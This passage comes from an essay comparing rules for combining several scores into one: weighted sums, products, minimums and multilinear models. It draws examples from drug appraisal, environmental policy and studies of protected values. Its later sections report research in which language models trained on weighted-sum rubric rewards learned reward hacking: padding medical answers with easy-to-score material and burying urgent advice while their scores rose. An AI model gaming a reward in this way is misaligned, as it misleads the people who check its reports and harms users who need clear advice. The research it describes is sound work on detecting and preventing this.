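A stricter calculation from their table of weights gives the placebo zero for all of these, as well as for cost-effectiveness, savings elsewhere and the type of benefit it offers. It can still reach 0.49 if it is safe, cheap and well studied, and is meant for a common, severe disease with no good treatment. Nearly half the weight in this framework is therefore on criteria that a placebo can satisfy.

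### Can better weights or criteria fix it?

Giving effectiveness more weight doesn't help much. Suppose all scores run from 0 to 1 and effectiveness has a weight of w. A useless treatment with top marks elsewhere gets 1 − w. A treatment with an effectiveness of e and nothing else in its favour gets we. The effective treatment is sure to win only if

w > 1/(1 + e)

For a modest effectiveness of 0.1, w must exceed 0.91, leaving less than 0.09 for all the other criteria together. Adjusting the weights can therefore make a weighted sum pass the treacle test only if the other criteria hardly count.

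One objection is that no committee would consider treacle or a smallpox programme. Morton answers that people shouldn't trust a rule in difficult cases if it gives absurd results in easy ones. This standard is too strict, because a rule can be a good approximation within a limited range and fail outside it. If a committee has already excluded everything that doesn't work, the remaining drugs may be similar enough in effectiveness that adding scores does little harm.

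Defenders of EVIDEM expect a committee's discussion to correct such problems. Marsh and colleagues doubt that discussion can make up for a formula whose assumptions are wrong, but they know of no research on the question.

Morton recommends a more promising answer, which is to change the criteria. Someone who likes to run or swim each morning may want to live near a park or a pool, but gains little from living near both. Instead of scoring the two separately, she should score how close each home is to somewhere she can exercise. Similarly, health appraisers could replace effectiveness and severity with a single criterion, such as how far a treatment closes the gap between patients' life expectancy and 90 per cent of the normal level. An ineffective treatment, such as treacle for plague, would then score nothing on this criterion, however severe the disease.

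Merging those two criteria solves only part of the problem. Convenience and good evidence are also worthless in a treatment that doesn't work, and treacle would still earn points for them until the analyst restructured those criteria too. Morton also suggests multiplying scores instead of adding them.

Swing weighting can show which criteria need restructuring by revealing when the importance of one depends on others. Morton, for example, would say that how much a disease's severity matters depends on how well the treatment works and how many people it helps. In the chest-pain checklist, a developer could replace completeness with a criterion for information that the patient can use once help is on the way, and score it only if the answer tells him to get help. Answer B's long account of heart tests would then get no points, and the developer could still add the scores together.

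### Weak and strong sustainability

Environmental economists have a similar debate about whole economies. Under weak sustainability, a country may use up its forests and fish stocks if it builds enough roads, machines and other capital to replace their value. Under strong sustainability, people can replace natural assets only to a limited extent, so economic growth cannot make up for some losses. A weighted sum fits weak sustainability. Munda writes that whether to allow compensation, and how much, is "the real issue in sustainability policies".

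His example comes from the Dutch province of Limburg, where a company that dominated the country's cement industry was running out of places to dig marl, a lime-rich rock. The best new site was the Plateau van Margraten, an area of farmland with a unique physical structure. Mining would have badly damaged the plateau, but refusing permission threatened the industry with almost total collapse and an already weak region with unemployment. Analysts compared seven options, from a mining concession for the whole area to closing the company, on 13 economic, social and environmental criteria. In a weighted sum of such criteria, enough jobs and cement could make up for any amount of damage to the plateau.

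Munda (2003), in *Multicriteria Assessment*, argues for limiting compensation because people have different and equally legitimate ideas of what matters. An analyst therefore can't convert landscape and employment into one unit without taking sides. He argues that weighting criteria amounts to weighting groups in society, and he wants each criterion to stay in its original units. He also asks whether minorities should have some veto power. He suggests that if a project in the Amazon threatened an indigenous community, considering the community's survival might be more ethical than inviting its members to a focus group.

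Munda also doesn't want any single dimension to dictate the result, and he looks for compromises that take every dimension into account at once. EnvJustice's *Social multi criteria evaluation* (2015) explains that weights in his approach express importance, not rates of exchange, and that criteria with small weights can still influence the outcome.

Any decision about the plateau exchanges some landscape for some jobs, even if nobody writes down a rate, but a single decision commits the authorities to much less than a rate would. If they allowed mining on half the plateau, they would show only that they thought those jobs were worth that damage. A weighted sum with a fixed scale would also commit them to accepting twice the damage for twice as many jobs, and to applying the same rate to the last such plateau in the country.

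### How many people refuse to trade?

Some people reject such exchanges altogether. Spash and Hanley (1994), in *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, asked 198 members of the public how much they would give to save a Scottish pine forest from felling. They also asked whether animals, plants or ecosystems had a right to protection whatever it cost society. Of the 198, 148 (74.7 per cent) said yes. Yet 102 of them named a sum, usually a small one relative to their income. Taken literally, their belief implies that they would give up everything beyond what they needed to live on.

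The other 46, 23.2 per cent of the sample, offered nothing. Spash and Hanley conclude that about a quarter of people have lexicographic preferences, which put nature ahead of any amount of money. But only 31 of the 46 gave as their reason that the law should protect biodiversity, and someone could believe that and still accept a limit on what taxpayers spend. Most respondents were also totally unfamiliar with the definition of biodiversity that the interviewers read out. In an earlier American survey, Stevens and others also found lexicographic preferences in about a quarter of respondents, but around 70 per cent gave answers that fitted neither this pattern nor ordinary economic theory.

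Spash (2000), in *Ethical Motives and Charitable Contributions in Contingent Valuation*, tested people's principles harder. Interviewers questioned over 1,000 residents and tourists in Jamaica and a similar number in Curaçao about protecting coral reefs. In Jamaica, 79 per cent accepted a personal duty to prevent harm to the reef regardless of the cost. Only 14 per cent still did when the interviewer said this would threaten their standard of living. In Curaçao, the share fell from 68 to 27 per cent.

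People in an English study of a proposed wetland were firmer about birds. Of the 713 respondents, 37 per cent said that endangered birds had rights. When these people were asked to imagine that protecting the birds would reduce their own living standard to the minimum, more of them stood by the birds' rights than accepted that some species might die out. The two studies suggest that firm refusal is a minority view and much rarer than people's first answers imply, but they asked different questions about different places, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for the public.

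Psychologists call a value that people refuse to trade a protected value. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people maintain these refusals when asked to reconsider. In one experiment, participants said that no benefit could justify 48 per cent of a set of harms, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. After they tried to imagine a big enough benefit, the figure fell to 34 per cent. It hardly changed for harms they had not been asked to reconsider. In a similar experiment, though, the overall share fell only from 57 to 54 per cent.

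The probability of harm made a bigger difference. In another experiment, participants judged a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as wiping out a wild plant. Even when they had said they would accept no harm at all, they approved the wheat in 43 per cent of cases if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. They approved it in 7.5 per cent of cases when the chance was 1 in 10. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as strong opinions that people hold weakly.

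That phrase slightly overstates the evidence. When participants thought of exceptions to protected values, 20 of their examples exchanged like for like, such as losing some species to save more, and only 9 exchanged the value for something different. Being willing to sacrifice one species to save ten doesn't imply being willing to sacrifice it for money. Accepting a 1 in 10 million chance of destruction is also weak evidence of what people would accept in return for certain destruction.

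### The cost of an absolute rule

Refusing all trade-offs between criteria can also produce bad choices. Suppose a developer ranks answers about chest pain by urgency and uses the other criteria only to break ties. An answer that scores 90 for urgency and 0 for both accuracy and completeness would then beat one that scores 89 for urgency and 100 for the other two, even though the one-point difference could easily be an error by the judge model. Similarly, an environmental planner who put habitat protection first would reject a new hospital to avoid damaging a few square metres of meadow.

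Absolute values can also conflict. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being president and having to cut one of two programmes. Even when both programmes served values that the participants had called protected, in 66 per cent of cases they saw nothing immoral in cutting either one. Anyone who treats several values as absolute needs some way of trading them off when they conflict.

Risk creates a deeper problem for giving one value absolute priority. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such priority threatens to make a theory irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. A rule against killing that applied only when death was certain would almost never apply. If it covered any risk of death, it would forbid driving to work. If it covered only risks above 1 in 1,000, it would allow 2,000 separate acts that each carried a risk of 1 in 2,000. If those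 risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the acts kills somebody is 63 per cent.

These objections count against banning all compensation, but they don't justify allowing it without limit. People can refuse to exchange a species for money and still ignore a tiny risk to it, as many of Baron and Leshner's participants did. They need a rule for how large a loss or risk must be before trading stops.

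### Preconditions and prohibitions

The treacle test and the surveys illustrate different reasons for not adding scores. Effectiveness is a precondition, because a treatment's low price and pleasant taste are worth nothing if it doesn't work. For some people, wiping out a species is prohibited, so they think nobody may build a dam that wipes out a kind of fish, even though its electricity would still be useful.

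An analyst can tell a precondition from a prohibition by asking how much good scores on the other criteria are worth when the criterion in question is at its worst. It is a precondition if those scores are then worth nothing, and a prohibition if they are worth as much as before but people still reject the option.

An analyst should treat preconditions and prohibitions differently. A precondition can usually be met in degrees. If a drug works half as well, its convenience may be worth about half as much, and a treatment with a 10 per cent chance of working is worth roughly a tenth of one that is sure to work. Merging criteria can capture this, but it can't capture a prohibition, because the dam's electricity keeps its full value even if the dam is forbidden. The two kinds of failure also rank differently. Harmless but useless treacle is about as good as doing nothing, whereas a forbidden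 dam should rank below leaving the river alone.

*Protected Values* (1997) proposes that prohibitions express absolute rules about actions rather than about consequences. Baron and Leshner cite later work in which people with a protected value for forests were less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. They would have been more willing than others if they had cared only about how much forest survived.

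AI developers may use "safety" to mean both preconditions and prohibitions. Telling the man with chest pain to call an ambulance is a precondition, since a lesson on heart tests won't help him if he stays at home. An answer that gives him perfect advice but illustrates it with a named patient's medical record violates a prohibition. It is unacceptable even though the record doesn't make the advice less useful. If a single safety score covers both failures, a developer can't treat one as a precondition and the other as a prohibition.

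## What happened when language models were trained on weighted sums

Answer B in the chest-pain example is imaginary, but researchers have trained models that write much like it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. A team trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (4 and 8 billion parameters), to answer medical questions. Each question had a checklist of roughly 30 criteria from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. The reward was a weighted sum of a judge model's verdicts on these criteria, and the team trained each version three times with GRPO.

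The researchers then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench's clinical conversations. Coverage is the score on the detailed marking scheme for each conversation, which developers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training. An answer meets these criteria if it gets the main decision right for the patient, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both.

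Training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. According to one of them, a wordy or indirect referral could distract the user from seeking care.

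When the team repeated the 4B runs and tested the model every 50 steps, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps and ended at 23.8. A developer who looked only at the final coverage score would have thought the training had worked.

### Why the model collects easy points

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i. Leaving penalties aside, the expected reward is

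E[R] = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Each criterion therefore adds points at a fixed rate, however hard it is to meet. A small model often lacks the clinical reasoning to choose correctly between an ambulance and a routine appointment, but reminding the patient to drink water takes almost no reasoning. With 30 equally weighted criteria, a response loses 3.3 points out of 100 for getting the decision wrong and gains 6.7 for two easy reminders.

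The team checked these incentives before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct but unrequested material raised it by 22.7. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore score higher by dropping its most important advice and naming one more relevant item.

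### Same criteria, different rules

The team's alternative, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of care, such as ruling out an emergency, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. The language model also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition under which the answer gets no points for that group. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups. An answer that makes the situation seem non-urgent gets no points for recognising an emergency, whatever else it includes.

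To find out which change mattered, the team trained several other versions of the 4B model. One used ProRubric's groups but kept the original wording of every criterion and had no failure clauses. Another used the original checklist but had the judge read the whole list and give one overall score from 1 to 10, as in Gunjal and colleagues' second method. Two more kept the weighted sum. In one, the team tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicates, and penalised needless tests. In the other, they halved the maximum answer length.

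| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
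| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, about a third. Coverage also rose slightly, so the recovery was not just a result of the model learning less.

The new weights didn't help. If all the criteria started with equal weights, tripling the weights of the critical ones would have raised their share of the points from 13.5 to about 38 per cent, so the other criteria would still have accounted for most of the points. This is consistent with the treacle test, which a weighted sum passes only if the other criteria have very little weight.

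Shortening the answers by 42 per cent also made almost no difference. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test doesn't rule out that length causes some of the harm.

The team also tried the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by β. At β = 0.04, the model trained on the weighted sum kept its appropriateness score at 49.3, but its coverage rose only to 28.4, so it had learned little. ProRubric worked better with the penalty. At β = 0.01, it scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

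In medicine, the best method was plain imitation, which trained a model to copy example answers, each chosen from six because it had the highest checklist score. The model's appropriateness was 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. A checklist total can apparently be good enough for choosing examples and still do harm as a training target. But the 8B version of the imitation model lost 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, whereas training on the weighted sum had raised the score by 6.9.

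### Limits of the experiment

Appropriateness stayed below the untrained model's 54.1 under every reward rule. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so extra material can still raise the reward. Judges that compared pairs of medical answers without seeing a checklist gave conflicting results on whether ProRubric had improved the model. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric-trained model's answer over the untrained model's about two-thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's 80 per cent of the time.

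All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since a version with partial credit, which scores each group from 0 to 3, did about as well. Putting the whole checklist into a single group gave an appropriateness of 36.9 but a coverage of only 33.5. For about two-thirds of the prompts, all eight sampled answers then got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those prompts.

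The team scored answers in four fields on the same general criteria, such as dealing with the main request first and avoiding repetition. Training on the weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The team couldn't explain the increase.

The science checklists are shorter and often ask for a derivation, so an answer earned nothing for just naming an item. Changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points in science, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria. ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a test of research questions where thoroughness is the aim (61.1 against 62.9 for the 4B models).

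All these scores come from AI judges. On a set of answers that physicians had also marked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with them was 0.62, close to an average physician's 0.65. On criteria about how complex an answer should be, its agreement was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician. Scores from a judge in the same family as the one used in training also showed that the weighted sum lowered appropriateness, but only from 78.0 to 69.8. Those scores put ProRubric with partial credit level with the untrained model. GPT-5.6-luna's scores showed a large drop, from 33.7 to 14.4. The direction of the change in medicine is therefore much better established than its size.

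### Incomplete checklists

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar reversal in May and explained it differently. The team trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on weighted sums of medical and scientific criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the judges' verdicts.

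With the weak judge, the reward rose much faster than the panel's scores. Near the start of training, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the points the medical model had newly gained, and by the end this share had risen to 65 per cent. The judge had often accepted half of a two-part requirement or credited something the answer only implied. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

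The reversal still occurred with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained medical model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged the answers without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

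Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the checklists left too much out. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent rewarded it for being correct or avoiding something. Listing the facts that should appear in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the model's score on the first kind of criterion rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

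As Mahmoud and colleagues say, this evidence is correlational, and they trained each version only once. Every run used a weighted sum, so the experiment can't separate the effect of missing criteria from the effect of adding scores. The decline was smaller on HealthBench, whose marking schemes contain more criteria that penalize errors. But the team tested the same trained model there, so the smaller decline doesn't show that training with a more balanced marking scheme would have produced a better model.

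Both papers also took their medical checklists from RubricHub. The collapse reported in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may therefore depend partly on criteria that mostly reward mentioning things.

### Mistakes by the judge

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, attribute more of the problem to the judge. They took 1,000 answers that had earned points during training and had a stronger model delete everything that a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the points in 82.0 per cent of the cases where it had given them before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 per cent.

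This kind of error, which better aggregation can't fix, may explain why deleting the key advice lowered scores so little in the September experiment. Under ProRubric, the same deletion lowered the score by only 2.2 points, although the answer should have lost all the points for the group. Some answers had probably failed that group already and had no points there to lose. Two 2026 papers also focus on the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats reward hacking as a model learning to exploit its judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers. *Rubric Dropout* measures it by how far the training judge overrates answers compared with a stronger one.

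To remedy this, Fan and Yoon have the judge also check whether the required content is present and supported, and they give each criterion the lowest of the three scores. Their method also revises unclear criteria and adjusts weights during training, but it still adds the criteria up. Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on a difficult part of HealthBench was 8.8 before training, 10.6 after training on an ordinary weighted sum, and 13.0 after training with their method. The ordinary weighted sum's gain in accuracy doesn't contradict the fall in appropriateness, because an answer can be more accurate and still make the most important advice hard to find. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once.

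### Credit without the prerequisite

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, look at dependencies between criteria, as Morton did with ineffective treatments. In a weighted sum, an answer can earn points for using evidence well even if the evidence is false. Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark which criteria are prerequisites for others. If an answer probably fails a prerequisite, the criteria that depend on it lose some of their credit:

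qᵢ = pᵢ × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, from 0 to 1, and qᵢ is the adjusted score. The product is taken over the criterion's prerequisites j, and λⱼᵢ is the share of credit the criterion keeps if prerequisite j fails. Lv and colleagues set this share at 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. They set it at 0 where a criterion applies only in certain situations, such as a penalty for leaving out a warning that only medical advice needs.

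Suppose urgency is a strong prerequisite for completeness in the chest-pain example. Answer B scores 20 on urgency, so it keeps 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of its completeness points, and its total falls from 70 to 44.4. Answer A scores 90 on urgency, keeps 0.92 of its completeness points and wins with 62.7.

Lv and colleagues trained two models three times each and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 66.4 after training on the weighted sum and 72.6 with GEAR. A stricter version, which removed all credit whenever a prerequisite failed, scored 64.0, below the weighted sum. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The links between criteria also had to be correct. With random links, the medical score was 55.8, compared with 56.7 for the weighted sum and 62.9 for GEAR.

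To check whether clearer criteria would have been enough, they also wrote the prerequisites into the text of each criterion and added the scores as usual. The average result over both models was 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original weighted sum and 73.3 for GEAR, so the clearer wording achieved a little over half of GEAR's gain.

Lv and colleagues' main results are checklist scores, so they wouldn't show whether answers got worse in ways that no criterion covers. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties. But these people were judging how well the answers fitted the checklist, and they weren't experts checking the facts.

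### Aggregation or missing criteria?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents aggregation as the main cause of the reversal, but one of its own experiments also supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The team added a single criterion to every checklist, asking the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose under all three rules:

| Reward | Original checklist | With the added criterion |
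|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Under the weighted sum, the new criterion recovered 8.2 points, almost as many as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria. ProRubric and the new criterion together recovered 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains. The two explanations therefore seem to describe different faults that let a model raise its score by padding. The aggregation rule affects how many points the model gains for items mentioned in an added paragraph, and the criteria determine whether it loses any for wasting the reader's time.

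The case for missing criteria is weaker than these numbers suggest. The added criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria in the test, so some of the gain may come from training closer to the test. The training judge also applied the criterion badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of cases in which the judge had failed the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and found that about half of those verdicts were wrong.

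Some of the evidence for aggregation has a similar problem. A judge that gives one overall score can mark down a rambling answer even if no criterion mentions rambling, and ProRubric's failure clauses are in effect new criteria. The cleanest evidence comes from the version that grouped the original criteria. Its three runs scored between 31.9 and 38.8 for appropriateness, all above the weighted sum's range of 24.3 to 28.4. This is good evidence that the rule for combining scores matters in medicine, at least with these checklists, but it leaves most of the loss unexplained. Even the best combination in the table is 10 points below the untrained model, and mistakes by the judge could account for some of that gap.

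No other team seems to have repeated the experiment by early December 2026, and the evidence from related work is mixed. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared rewards for following complex instructions. A model rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1, while one rewarded for the share of criteria it met scored 53.6. The strict rule suits that task because tests of instruction following also tend to require that every instruction be followed. But a model trained under such a rule may rarely receive any reward, according to *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the strict rule only to essential criteria, giving no reward to an answer that fails any of them.

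Two other results suggest that the weighted sum is not the only problem. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found a single overall rating noisy on reasoning tasks and preferred to add up separate verdicts, the opposite of what worked in medicine. Yazdani and colleagues replaced point totals with an estimate of overall quality, which improved one model but gave results close to those of the weighted sum with two others.

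Better criteria can also produce large gains. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a 4B model on medical checklists. Two experts rated 99.3 per cent of the criteria in these checklists clinically relevant, compared with about 86 per cent for checklists from a single generator. The model's score on the hardest HealthBench questions rose by 32.68 points. But that score measures coverage, and in the September experiment coverage also rose while appropriateness fell by half.

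## Products, minimums and grouped criteria

A weighted sum is one way to get a single number from several scores. Other rules make it harder for good scores to offset a bad one. The rules differ mainly in how much one more point on a criterion is worth when that criterion, or another, is low. In a weighted sum, another point of urgency adds 0.3 to the total whether urgency is at 20 or 90.

### Multiplying the scores

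A weighted product, also called a weighted geometric mean, raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

P(a) = s₁(a)^w₁ × s₂(a)^w₂ × … × sₙ(a)^wₙ

With the usual weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, answer A in the chest-pain example gets 60.3 and answer B gets 57.7, so A wins. One more point on criterion k is worth about

wₖ × P / sₖ

and this amount grows as the score sₖ falls. For B, another point of urgency adds 0.87 to the total and another point of completeness adds 0.23. For A, whose urgency is already high, the figures are 0.20 and 0.60. A point of urgency is therefore worth 3.75 points of completeness in B but only a third of a point in A. If an answer has the same score on every criterion, its exchange rates are the same as in the weighted sum.

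The product limits compensation but still allows some. If the judge had given B 24 for urgency instead of 20, B would have won by 61.0 to 60.3. Only a score of exactly zero makes the total zero, so a completely useless treatment gets nothing, as the treacle test requires, but a nearly useless one can still do well. With two equally weighted criteria, a drug that scores 5 for effectiveness and 100 for convenience beats one that scores 30 and 15.

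Weighted products therefore need scales with a meaningful zero. Suppose the judge's urgency scale starts at 10 instead of 0, so that both answers gain 10 points with no change in their text. Each weighted sum rises by 3 and the order stays the same, but the products become 62.3 for A and 65.2 for B, and B wins. Doubling every urgency score would not change the order, because it multiplies both products by the same factor. Min-max scaling is much worse, since it sets the lowest score on each criterion to zero. With only A and B in the set, each has the lowest score on at least one criterion, so both products are zero.

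Morton suggests multiplication as a remedy for models that fail his tests, and he points out that health agencies already use it in a limited way. Suppose an agency normally pays up to £30,000 for a year of healthy life but accepts £50,000 for patients near death. It is then multiplying those patients' health gains by 5/3, so a treatment that gives them no gain still scores zero.

His example of a full multiplicative index is Thailand's ISafE score. Jitruknatee, Tosanguan and colleagues (2020), in *A Review on the Selection of Drugs in Thai Heath Care*, describe how the committee for the country's list of essential medicines has used it since 2004. The score runs from 0 to 1 and covers the information available about a medicine, its safety, its ease of use and its efficacy. Medicines that score above the median for their group go on to a cost comparison:

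adjusted cost = cost of a day's treatment / ISafE score

The committee tends to adopt medicines with a low adjusted cost. Because the components are multiplied, halving one halves the score and doubles the adjusted cost. A medicine with no efficacy scores zero, so a low price can't compensate. But the median cut-off depends on the other medicines in the group, so adding several poor ones could let a mediocre one through. Since 2008, expensive medicines have also had to undergo an economic evaluation.

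### Minimums and interactions

The minimum is stricter than the product. It takes an option's lowest score as its total, so A gets 40 and B gets 20. A one-point gain on the lowest criterion raises the total by one point, and gains on other criteria don't change it.

A's lowest score is for completeness, so training on the minimum would push answers like A to say more about heart attacks, but would not reward a clearer instruction to call an ambulance. An answer with 41 on all three criteria would beat A, despite being far worse on urgency and accuracy. The minimum also requires scores to be comparable across criteria, because it treats 40 for completeness as being as bad as 40 for urgency. If the judge marks completeness harshly, completeness will decide most totals.

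The multilinear model keeps the weighted sum and adds terms in which scores multiply each other. For two criteria scored from 0 to 1, it is

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₁₂s₁s₂

One more unit of the first criterion is worth w₁ + w₁₂s₂. When w₁₂ is positive, a gain on one criterion is worth more when the other is high, as a precondition requires. Suppose a developer thinks completeness has value only in proportion to urgency. She can move its whole weight of 0.4 to the interaction between the two. A then gets 27 points for urgency, 21 for accuracy and 0.4 × 0.9 × 40 = 14.4 for completeness. B gets 6, 24 and 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8.

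| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Worth of a point of urgency in A | Worth of a point of urgency in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 64 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weighted product | 60.3 | 57.7 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 40 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Multilinear | 62.4 | 38 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

In this example, Lv and colleagues' GEAR gives the same totals as a multilinear model with 0.08 of the weight on completeness alone and 0.32 on its interaction with urgency. GEAR avoids the main difficulty with multilinear models, the number of weights, by using a language model to determine which criteria depend on which. People already find it hard to weight individual items, and a multilinear model can also need weights for their interactions. Four criteria have 11 possible interactions, counting those among three or four criteria, and a 20-item checklist has more than a million.

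### Simulated drug trials

Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compared the weighted sum, the product and the multilinear model on simulated drug trials. They also included the Scale Loss Score (SLoS), which adds up penalties that become infinite as any score approaches zero:

L = (1/s₁)^w₁ + (1/s₂)^w₂ + … + (1/sₙ)^wₙ

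A lower total is better. They didn't test the minimum.

Each simulated trial compared two drugs, with 100 patients on each, and recorded one benefit and one side effect, which had equal weight. The benefit score was the probability of benefit, and the risk score was 1 minus the probability of the side effect. The first drug had one of nine profiles and the second had one of 81. The team simulated each of the resulting 729 scenarios 2,500 times. A rule recommended a drug if, given the data, the probability that it had the better total was above 80 per cent, and otherwise recommended neither. The table shows, for four scenarios, the percentage of trials in which each rule recommended the first drug.

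| First drug (benefit, risk) | Second drug (benefit, risk) | Weighted sum | Multilinear | Product | SLoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 20%, 10% | 2 | 8 | 70 | 90 |
| 50%, 50% | 70%, 70% | 20 | 25 | 49 | 61 |
| 10%, 10% | 60%, 70% | 68 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 90% | 80%, 90% | 75 | 68 | 27 | 23 |

The last row is the only one in which one drug is plainly worse, since the second has the same risk and less benefit. The weighted sum and the multilinear model recommended the worse drug in 1 per cent of trials, the product in 13 per cent and SLoS in 17 per cent. When the risk score is about 0.1, a few extra side effects among 100 patients can change the product by more than the difference in benefit does. Menzies and colleagues answer that nobody should recommend either drug. That is reasonable for a regulator, but a model in training has to learn from comparisons between poor answers,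 especially early on.

In the other three rows, which drug is poorer depends on how people value benefit and risk. Menzies and colleagues prefer the product and SLoS because both satisfy two principles. The first is that nobody wants a drug with almost no benefit or extreme risk, however good it is otherwise. The second is that people accept a larger increase in risk for the same gain in benefit when the initial benefit is small. Under the product, a rise in benefit from 20 to 30 per cent offsets a rise in risk from 10 to 40 per cent, but a rise in benefit from 70 to 80 per cent offsets a rise in risk only from 10 to 21 per cent. SLoS would be expected to do well by this standard, because Saint-Hilary had earlier proposed it to satisfy these principles.

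The first principle oddly ranks a drug that helps 10 per cent of patients and harms 90 per cent above doing nothing. Doing nothing has no benefit and no risk, so its product is zero, while the drug gets 0.1. The weighted sum gives doing nothing 0.5 and the drug 0.1, which is surely the better judgement if the harm is as serious as the benefit is valuable.

This matters in the team's real example, a trial of the antidepressants fluoxetine and venlafaxine against a placebo. With equal weights on treatment response and three side effects, the probability that fluoxetine was better than the placebo was 7.2 per cent under the weighted sum, 37.0 per cent under the product and 47.3 per cent under SLoS. Part of the gap comes from where the team set the zero on the response scale. They set it at 20 per cent of patients responding, which makes fluoxetine's benefit score 1.5 times the placebo's. With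 the zero at 0 per cent, the ratio would be 1.2.

The product and SLoS also had the advantage of being less sensitive to whether benefits and side effects tended to occur in the same patients. When the team introduced this correlation, the chance of recommending the first drug changed by at least 5 percentage points in 13.9 per cent of scenarios under the weighted sum, 6.0 per cent under the product and 3.4 per cent under SLoS. The multilinear model behaved much like the weighted sum throughout, mostly because the team gave the interaction only 0.2 of the weight. A larger weight would have moved it closer to the product.

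### From adding logarithms to OpenAI's product

Products appeared in AI training in 2024, when Wang and colleagues proposed transforming rewards before adding them. Each transformed reward is the logarithm of an answer's chance of beating a reference answer on one criterion, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying those chances. If the judgements on each criterion are independent for a given answer, the product is the probability that the answer beats the reference on every criterion, so the sum works like a logical "and".

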